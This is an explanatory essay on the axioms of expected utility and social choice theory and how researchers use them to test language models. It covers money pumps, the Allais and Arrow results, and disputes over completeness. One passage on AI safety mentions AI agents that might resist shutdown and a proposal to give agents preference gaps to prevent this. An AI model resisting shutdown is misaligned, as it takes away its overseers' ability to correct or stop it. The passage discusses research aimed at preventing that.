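# Testing AI systems against axioms of expected utility and social choice theory

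## The axioms and the theorems behind the tests

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how one person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Social choice theory is about how to turn the preferences of many people into one decision for all of them. Both theories start from axioms, which are conditions such as "anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C". Researchers now use these axioms to test AI systems, mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a series of choices and check whether its answers satisfy the axioms.

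In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models against four axioms of expected utility theory. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered straight away. The difference was large enough that the researchers left the second group out of their later measurements of attitudes to risk.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of expected utility theory in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the central result of social choice theory, appeared in 1951 and came out of his work as a graduate student.

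### Preferences and lotteries

A preference, in this literature, is a comparison from some chooser's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from words like "good", which apply to one thing at a time, and from impersonal claims that one thing simply is better than another. The basic relation is weak preference. The symbols A ≽ B mean that the chooser finds A at least as good as B. Two further relations follow from it:

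- Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

A chooser who is indifferent between two options has compared them and found them equally good, while a chooser with a gap in their preferences has reached no comparison.

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ticket with a 60 per cent chance of $50 and a 40 per cent chance of $200 is a lottery, and its average payoff is $110. Outcomes can be anything the chooser cares about, such as money, holidays or illnesses. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, one in which that outcome has probability 1.

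A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. The expression pL + (1−p)N means playing lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. Suppose L is a coin flip for $100 or nothing, and N is a certain $40. An even mixture of the two pays $100 with probability 1/4, nothing with probability 1/4 and $40 with probability 1/2. In the theory, the two-stage description and the multiplied-out one are the same lottery. Someone whose answer depends on which description they read violates this assumption, which is prior to the four axioms.

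### The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

For any lotteries L, M and N:

- *Completeness*: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The chooser can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Preferences never run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p, from 0 to 1, such that M ∼ pL + (1−p)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
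- *Mixture independence*: for every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Mixing both options in equal proportion with the same third lottery leaves the preference between them as it was.

Each of the four has its critics, and mixture independence has the most.

Completeness and transitivity together are enough to rank a finite set of options, with ties allowed, and to assign numbers that rise with the ranking. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one numbered 2 and 4, the other 0 and 5. An even gamble over the first pair averages 3 and an even gamble over the second averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order and raises the second average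 to 5, which makes the second gamble look better. The other two axioms make the gaps between the numbers meaningful, so that averages can be compared.

Continuity makes outcomes comparable through risk. It rules out outcomes of infinite value and outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however tiny, is worth taking for a small improvement.

*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, by Fishburn and Wakker, traces how von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on mixture independence without stating it. Their 1944 book mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries, whereas modern treatments mix single lotteries. Mixing classes only makes sense if swapping one member of a class for another never changes how good the mixture is, which amounts to mixture independence. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the condition in 1950, in the same issue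 of *Econometrica*. Malinvaud explained in 1952 where the book had assumed it, but the 1953 edition still did not list it among the axioms.

The argument for the independence condition relies on a lottery's prizes excluding each other. Goods that a person owns together can affect one another's value, as a left shoe gains value from a right shoe, but nobody receives two prizes from one draw. So, the argument goes, the prize that L and M share after mixing cannot make either of them better or worse. Fishburn and Wakker also list three versions of the condition, for indifference, weak preference and strict preference, which are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. The strict version is the convenient one for anybody who can only record which option a model picked, because a single pick does not reveal indifference.

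### What their theorem proves

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries and mixtures that one can build from them. A chooser's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number u(x) for each outcome x, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, in which the utility of each outcome of L is multiplied by its probability. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a computer-checked version of the proof.

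One direction of the theorem has a short proof. If someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, then the value of pL + (1−p)N is p·EU(L) + (1−p)·EU(N), and the value of pM + (1−p)N has the same second term. That term cancels in the comparison, so the person ranks the two mixtures the same way they rank L and M, which is mixture independence. The other three axioms follow just as easily from the properties of real numbers.

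The other direction builds the utility function from preferences. If the chooser prefers the best outcome to the worst, then by continuity every outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery with only those two as prizes. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By mixture independence, the chooser is indifferent between any lottery and the one made by replacing each of its prizes with the matching best-or-worst lottery. The result is a single lottery between the best and the worst, in which the total chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, the expected utility of the original. Since a bigger chance of the best outcome is better, the chooser ranks lotteries by that sum.

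The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an example about holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and any two scales that fit the same preferences differ in this way, by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The entry compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zeros and different units. Both utility scales rank options in the same order. For example, a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise scores higher than an even chance of Bangkok or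 Amsterdam on both, by 0.4 to 0.375 on the first scale and 2.6 to 2.5 on the second.

The theorem does not settle what a chooser should value or how much risk they should take. Someone who consistently prefers less money to more satisfies all four axioms. As an example of differing attitudes to risk, two people are offered a choice between $40 for certain and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The first person's utility equals the dollar amount, so the options have expected utilities of 40 and 50, and they flip the coin. The second person's utility equals the square root of the dollar amount, so the expected utilities are about 6.3 and 5, and they take the $40. Both maximise expected utility, but only the first is risk-neutral, meaning that they rank money lotteries by average payoff alone.

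Expected utility theory permits maximising expected gains but does not require it, a distinction that testers of AI systems sometimes miss. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models, left without instructions, maximise expected gains, and they described this as what the theory prescribes. In their measurements, Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, valued gains almost exactly in proportion to their size. When the researchers prompted it to act fearful, its utility curve became more cautious, which breaks no axiom. But the prompt also distorted how the model weighed probabilities, so that even a high stated chance of winning counted for little. That conflicts with the theorem, because expected utility weights each outcome by its actual probability.

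### Arrow's framework and theorem

Utility constructed this way has no common unit across people. Two travellers can both place Bangkok's utility three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Their preferences over lotteries would look identical, so those preferences provide no basis for adding one traveller's utility to the other's. Arrow accepted this and worked only with rankings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts.

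The setting is a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite group of people. Each person has a complete and transitive ranking of the options, possibly with ties. The full set of these individual rankings is a profile. A social welfare function is a rule that turns every profile into one group ranking. It might be a voting system or, in the case that matters for AI, a model that reads everyone's preferences and reports an order for the group. Arrow asked which rules of this kind meet five conditions:

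- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible profile. Three options allow 13 different rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.
- *Social ordering*: the group ranking is always complete and transitive.
- *The Pareto condition*: if every person strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking places x strictly above y.
- *Arrow's independence*: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the group ranking of x against y is also the same in both.
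- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive. Suppose voter 1 ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them y, z, x, and voter 3 ranks them z, x, y. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. In pairwise votes, x therefore beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. As a result, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the winner. If x meets y first and the winner meets z, then z wins, but if y meets z first and the winner meets x, then x wins.

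Of Arrow's five conditions, majority voting fails only the requirement that the rule always produce a group ranking. Copying one person's ranking every time meets that requirement but makes that person a dictator. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on each person's list and adds them up, always produces a ranking and has no dictator, but it violates Arrow's independence condition. With only two options, majority voting satisfies all five conditions. With more options, it can still produce a ranking if preferences follow certain patterns. For example, it always does so when an odd number of voters all arrange the options along the same line, such as temperature, and like options less the further they lie from a favourite point.

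Arrow's five conditions cannot serve as a checklist the way the four expected utility axioms can. A chooser can satisfy all four axioms at once, but a rule for groups that must handle every profile has to violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, and violating one may be necessary to satisfy the rest. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments" and did not think every good rule should satisfy all of them.

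### Three conditions named independence

Two of the axioms so far have "independence" in their names, and a third condition is often called "independence" too. The three concern different things, and a test of one is no evidence about the others.

| Condition | What the tester changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture independence | Mixes both options with the same third lottery, in equal proportion | One chooser's preference between the two |
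| Menu independence | Adds a third option to the menu | One chooser's preference between the two |
| Arrow's independence | Changes how people rank other options | The group's ranking of the two |

The person in the earlier example takes $40 for certain over a coin flip for $100. Mixing each option with nothing, so that the option comes up only one time in ten, changes the choice to a 10 per cent chance of $40 or a 5 per cent chance of $100. Mixture independence requires someone who preferred the $40 before to prefer the 10 per cent chance of it now.

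The standard example for menu independence is set in a restaurant. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?* (Blin, 1976) adapts it from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant sees steak and spaghetti on the menu and picks steak as the safe bet. After learning that lobster is also available, the diner switches to spaghetti. This violates menu independence because a dish the diner doesn't order has reversed the preference between the other two. The switch is still sensible, since a kitchen that serves lobster can probably be trusted with spaghetti. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms govern comparisons of two lotteries and don't deal with menus. Menu independence is the further assumption that these comparisons stay the same when options are added.

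Arrow's independence needs two profiles. Take the three voters from the majority cycle, and suppose they change their minds about y alone:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x, y, z | y, z, x | z, x, y |
| After | y, x, z | z, x, y | y, z, x |

Voter 1 still prefers x to z, and the other two still prefer z to x, so Arrow's independence requires the group's ranking of x against z to stay the same. Majority voting satisfies this requirement, since z wins by two votes to one both times. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, violates it. Before the change, x and z tie with three points each, but afterwards z leads by three points to two.

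Arrow is partly responsible for the confusion between the last two conditions. He motivated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the polling. Blin points out that removing a candidate changes the menu, while Arrow's condition is about changes in people's preferences, and suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a better name. Deleting an option from a language model's menu and observing its choice tests menu independence. To test Arrow's condition, researchers would have to give the model two sets of voters, keep the options fixed, and change only the rankings that involve other options.

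### How the theorem makes a test possible

Nobody can observe a utility function directly, and decision theorists disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or a convenient summary of preferences. The claim that a language model maximises expected utility therefore looks hard to check. There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so a defender of the claim could always propose another if one failed to fit the model's choices.

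The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that if choices break one of its axioms, no utility function fits them, so there is no need to try any. It is a representation theorem, which *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) describes as an equivalence between a theoretical account of decisions and conditions on presumably observable data.

Suppose a model prefers $100 to nothing, strictly prefers $40 for certain to the coin flip for $100, and strictly prefers a 5 per cent chance of $100 to a 10 per cent chance of $40. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. The preference for $40 over the coin flip then means that the utility of $40 is above 0.5. The preference for the 5 per cent chance of $100 means that 0.05 is greater than 0.1 times the utility of $40, so the utility of $40 is below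 0.5. No utility function can meet both conditions, so the tester can show that the model violates expected utility theory without knowing how much it values $40.

Gilboa and colleagues caution that an equivalence between axioms and utility maximisation adds no evidence. If 78 per cent of people in a data set make choices that fit utility maximisation, then the same 78 per cent satisfy the matching axioms. The axioms help with diagnosis because they split one large claim into parts, so a tester can see which part failed. Gilboa and colleagues also note that the axioms of social choice capture ideas such as fairness rather than representing anyone's choices. Testing a group rule is therefore more direct, because the tester writes the profile and reads off the group ranking without having to infer a hidden utility.

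Passing a test proves less than failing one, because the axioms cover every lottery that one can build from the outcomes, while a tester sees only a few dozen or a few thousand choices. A system that passes every test has shown only that some utility function fits its answers so far. The relation ≽ is also fixed, whereas a real chooser may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

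## Which axioms bind every rational chooser and which are disputed

When a model's choices break one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, no utility function fits them. That alone doesn't show that the model has made a mistake, since someone could reply that fitting a utility function was never the aim. Philosophers have mostly answered by describing trades in which anyone who breaks the axiom ends up paying for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms this way, though its argument for continuity is weaker than the rest.

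### Transitivity

One of Gustafsson's examples of intransitive preferences is about coffee. A drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and has a sweet tooth. So they prefer one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one.

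Suppose the drinker holds the one-lump cup and would pay more than $1 to satisfy each of these preferences. A trader offers to swap it for the three-lump cup, then that for the two-lump cup, then that for the one-lump cup, charging $1 each time. The drinker accepts every trade and ends up with the original cup and $3 less. The trader can then repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the argument in 1955, using the example of a professor choosing among job offers.

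A drinker who foresees the trades can avoid being exploited. Suppose the offers stop as soon as the drinker refuses one. The drinker knows they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with one lump after paying three times. They would rather stop at three lumps, so they accept the first trade and refuse the second. They have then paid $1 for a cup they like better than the one they had.

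Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version and rearranges the offers. The drinker again starts with one lump and knows the whole schedule, but now the offers stop as soon as they accept one:

1. Keep the one-lump cup and pay $1.
2. Swap it for the two-lump cup.
3. Swap it for the three-lump cup.

The drinker would accept offer 3, because they prefer three lumps to one. Refusing offer 2 would therefore leave them with three lumps, and they prefer two, so they would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore leave them with two lumps. They prefer one lump to two by more than $1, so they accept offer 1 and pay the dollar. They could have kept the one-lump cup for nothing by refusing all three offers. The trader knows nothing that the drinker doesn't. Adding earlier rounds can push the loss past $1,000,000.

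Some critics recommend resolute choice, which means planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. But a resolute drinker who reaches offer 3 has to turn down a cup they prefer to the one in their hand. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should matter at any point, so an earlier plan is no reason to refuse. All the money pumps in the book depend on this assumption, so a chooser who rejects it can avoid them.

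Another response is to redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps the drinker prefers one lump to two but dislikes "one lump, paid for when I could have had it free". Gustafsson replies that if every such redescription were legitimate, no pattern of choices could be inconsistent. Two outcomes should count as different only if a rational person could care about the difference.

The case against strict cycles is therefore strong. It is harder to make against someone who breaks transitivity through indifference. Imagine a drinker who cares only about taste. They are indifferent between one lump and two, indifferent between two and three, and prefer three to one. The pump fails here because nothing requires them to make the swaps between cups that taste alike. Gustafsson gets the cycle back by letting chance pick the cup, for example with the roll of a die:

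| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Gamble 1 gives a cup at least as good as Gamble 2 does on every roll, and a better one on a 1 or 2. By the same reasoning, Gamble 2 is better than Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 is better than Gamble 1. The drinker therefore has a strict preference cycle over the gambles, even though all three give each cup with a one-in-three chance. This argument needs the extra premise that a gamble is better if its result is never worse on any roll and is better on some, and it assumes the drinker can compare every pair of cups.

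### Completeness

A chooser violates completeness when they neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the apple if it comes with a dollar, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose, even though they prefer the apple with the dollar to the apple alone.

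Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that allows such gaps. Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because he found it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a chooser who satisfies the other standard axioms has a set of utility functions rather than a single one. The chooser finds L at least as good as M only when every function in the set ranks L at least as high as M. If one function gives the apple 3 and the orange 2, and the other gives the apple 2 and the orange 3, the chooser has no preference between the two fruits. Adding a dollar to the apple raises its value by 0.1 on both functions, so the chooser prefers it to the plain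 apple but still has no preference between it and the orange.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that many of these pairs are comparable after all. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they aren't equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. Chang then imagines Talentlessi, a terrible painter who is obviously less creative than Mozart, improving by tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one tiny improvement in a single respect could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The philosopher John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness in the word "better", and Chang's chain of tiny steps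 does resemble the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Parity violates completeness as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it, because neither option is at least as good as the other.

In the simplest money pump against preference gaps, a chooser swaps an apple for an orange, then pays $1 to swap the orange for an apple. They have no preference between the options in either swap, and they end up with an apple, as before, and one dollar less. But nothing requires them to accept either swap, so a trader who tries this may exchange fruit without gaining the dollar.

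Writers on AI safety have nevertheless often claimed that theorems rule out such preferences in any capable agent. On this view, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argued that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, connects axioms to utility functions and doesn't involve trades or losses. Showing that violating an axiom leads to a loss requires a money-pump argument with its own premises, and Thornley thinks that argument fails for completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the fruit example, once it has given up the plain apple, it won't accept the apple with a $1 charge.

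Gustafsson's book contains a more forceful pump. The chooser starts with an apple and has no preference between apples and oranges, even if one of them costs $2 extra. The offers stop as soon as they accept one:

1. Keep the apple and pay $1.
2. Keep the apple and pay $2.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay $1.

At offer 4 the chooser could go either way. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving them with an orange and a $1 charge, and can't lead to anything they prefer to a free orange, so a cautious chooser accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between an apple with a $2 charge and an orange, and again they could go either way. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks paying $2 for the apple, and can't lead to anything they prefer to the apple at $1, so a cautious chooser accepts offer 1 and pays the $1.

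Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the apple will not pay $2 for it later, and one that has refused a free orange will not pay for an orange. The agent ends up with a free apple or a free orange. But the policy makes present choices depend on past refusals, which Gustafsson rejects as honouring sunk costs. The dispute over completeness therefore depends on the same assumption as the dispute over resolute choice, that past choices should not affect present ones.

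*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent can have gaps in its preferences, meaning pairs of options it cannot rank, and still never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The agent looks ahead, discards plans that are worse than others available to it, and chooses among the rest by avoiding any plan that was worse than another at an earlier stage. With the right planning method, the result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent already knows every option it could face, none of its gaps close in practice as it makes more choices. If new options turn up, the number of incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

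John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a different objection in *Why Not Subagents* (2023). In their example, two people share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They could do better if each agreed to drop his veto with some probability, chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. The deal then replaces some mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that systems with gaps in their preferences have a reason to close them.

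Thornley replied that the pair lose out only because they judge each swap separately. If they could foresee that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they would take both swaps and keep the gaps in their preferences. If they couldn't, they wouldn't know what they were missing and would have no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. He has also proposed building AI agents with deliberate gaps so that they don't resist shutdown. A test that counted every gap as an error would penalise these agents for an intended feature of their design.

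Some conditions apply even to a chooser with incomplete preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or full transitivity. This condition rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" judgments that contains a strict preference. A chooser who meets it could always extend its preferences to a complete and transitive ranking.

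Another candidate is stochastic dominance, the requirement to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets an apple and which gets an orange, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box has an even chance of holding either fruit, and only the left box has the dollar. But suppose the chooser's preferences are incomplete, so that they have no preference between the fruits even when one comes with a dollar. Then they have no preference between the boxes' actual contents, however the coin landed. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the chooser must still take the left box.

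### Mixture independence

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to mixture independence in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between lotteries 1 and 2 and another between lotteries 3 and 4. The usual modern amounts are these, with the probabilities written as tickets in a draw of 100:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
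| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose lottery 1, because it makes them rich for certain, and lottery 4, because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as big. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of $0 is 0, preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 means 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, while preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 means it is smaller.

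Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he made the same two choices when he first saw the problem. He then set the lotteries out as numbered tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery he picks, so he saw no reason to let them influence him. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets. Savage decided that he preferred the certain million on those tickets, switched from lottery 4 to lottery 3, and regarded the switch as correcting an error.

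Many people who see the table don't switch. Some would say that drawing ticket 1 in lottery 2 brings more than $0, because it also brings the knowledge of having thrown away a certain million. If that counts as a separate outcome, their choices break no axiom. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends them without redescribing anything. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble spreads its prizes as well as about their average utility. Her formula starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ in order from worst to best, the value is

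u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of gains that aren't certain. Give $0, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2. Lottery 1 is then worth 1, and lottery 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the cautious person takes the certain million. Lottery 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and lottery 4 is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so the same person takes lottery 4. These are Allais's choices, and the rule that produces them satisfies completeness and transitivity.

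Gustafsson has a money pump for this case as well. A fair coin will give the chooser lottery 3 on heads and lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to replace lottery 3 with lottery 4, or lottery 2 with lottery 1, for a $2 fee. Someone with Allais's preferences would accept either way. But before the toss, the packages with and without the swaps both give a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, so swapping would cost $2 without changing the overall chances. If the trader offers to go away for $1, a chooser who foresees this will pay, even though refusing the later swap would have cost nothing.

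The kind of cautious chooser Buchak describes also pays, unless they judge the whole plan before the toss and keep to it afterwards. Buchak accepts another drawback, that someone who follows her theory may sometimes turn down free information before making a decision. Decision theorists still dispute whether these drawbacks make Allais's choices irrational, so a tester who marks the choices wrong is taking Savage's side.

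The Ellsberg paradox often appears alongside Allais's, though it concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Offered a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the chance of drawing black is below one third, and the second implies that it is above one third. Gustafsson counts this as another violation of independence, and the pump against it has the same structure. The paradox lies outside the original von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, because the lotteries in that theorem have stated probabilities.

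### Continuity

If someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, the continuity axiom requires them to accept some chance of death, perhaps an extremely small one, to get the second bar. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for a candy bar.

Their behaviour suggests otherwise. People cross busy roads to buy candy, and someone who refused to trade any risk of death for anything else could hardly leave the house. Refusing a particular gamble also doesn't violate the axiom. Someone who maximises expected utility and assigns utility 0 to death, 0.999999999 to one candy bar and 1 to two will refuse any risk of death greater than one in a billion for the second bar. To violate the axiom, they would have to refuse at every probability above zero, which nobody can observe.

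Gustafsson's argument for continuity is nearly a money pump. Suppose the person who accepts no risk of death already has a gamble that gives two candy bars with near certainty and death otherwise. They would pay a fixed sum, say one cent, to remove the risk, however small it was, so an exploiter could collect the cent while giving up almost nothing. But the person does get rid of a risk of death, so this isn't a sure loss, and Gustafsson allows that the principle behind the argument may be less compelling than the one behind ordinary money pumps. Someone who thinks one outcome is infinitely worse than another can accept the conclusion, but they must then be willing to pay any finite amount for even the tiniest reduction in the risk, which Gustafsson considers fanatical.

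### Menu independence

The restaurant diner who switches from steak to spaghetti on hearing about the lobster has learned something from the menu. The economist Amartya Sen gave further cases in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In one, an acquaintance invites you home for tea, and you accept. If the invitation had been to tea or cocaine, you might well have declined, because you would have learned something about your host from the extra option. In another, a guest politely takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but takes an apple if there are two. The second apple makes it polite to take one, though the guest learns nothing new from it.

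Sen concluded that nobody can call a pattern of choices inconsistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. The usual reply is that the options have changed. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes, and the guest ranks them consistently. Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying home because staying would feel cowardly. This person may reasonably care about cowardice rather than the list of alternatives. "Staying home" can therefore count as two options, one cowardly and one not, and preferences over the new set of options have to be transitive.

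None of these excuses applies easily to a choice between fully described money lotteries. If the question states every prize and probability, a third lottery adds no information about the other two, and politeness is not a factor, so it is hard to defend switching between the original two when the third is added.

A chooser with gaps in their preferences can look inconsistent without being so. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange might pick either. If the menu also offers an apple with a dollar, they will stop picking the plain apple but may still pick the orange. The new option changes how often they choose each fruit without changing their preferences.

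### Arrow's conditions

No rule can meet all five of Arrow's conditions, so for each one we should ask whether someone designing a sensible rule could have a reason to give it up.

In 1970 Sen raised a serious objection to the Pareto condition, which Arrow had thought only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could reject. In Sen's example, one copy of a racy novel is available to a prude and an enthusiast. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the enthusiast read it. The enthusiast would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each person may decide about their own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the enthusiast reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both people prefer the prude reading it to the enthusiast reading it, so under the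 Pareto condition "the prude reads it" beats "the enthusiast reads it", and the group's preferences form a cycle. Respect for personal rights is therefore one reason to override a unanimous preference, and few other reasons have much support.

The economist James Buchanan was an early critic of the requirement that the group always have a complete and transitive ranking. He thought Arrow had applied a standard for individual rationality to groups that have no mind of their own. Arrow then defended the requirement as a way to stop the order of voting from deciding the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough to require that strict preference be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that if this weaker requirement is combined with the rest of Arrow's conditions, there must be a fixed set of people whose unanimous preference always wins, and each of whom can veto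 any preference they oppose.

Arrow's independence is the most criticized condition. For example, three housemates rank ten possible dinners. Two of them put curry fifth and pizza sixth, while the third puts pizza first and curry last. By majority, curry beats pizza. The Borda count, with nine points for first place and none for last, gives pizza 17 points and curry 10. The third housemate's ranking suggests a strong dislike of curry, and the other two seem not to care much, but a rule that satisfies Arrow's independence has to ignore this because it can use only which of the two dishes each person prefers.

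Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it excludes direct reports of how strongly people feel. His independence condition also excludes the indirect evidence of this in the rest of each ranking. That exclusion has some justification, since positions in a ranking are a crude measure of strength of preference. If the eight other dinners were all slight variations on pizza, the gap in the third housemate's ranking would show very little. Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include measurements of utility and comparisons between people, and a rule that uses such information is no less rational than one that doesn't.

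Unrestricted domain is a reasonable demand only when people's preferences could be anything. Arrow said that a rule needn't handle profiles that will never occur, such as people wanting less for themselves when everybody involved is known to be selfish. Whether a restriction prevents majority cycles depends on which preferences it rules out. Three selfish people dividing three slices of pie can still end up in a cycle. If the options are (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), where the numbers are the slices each person gets, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by two votes to one.

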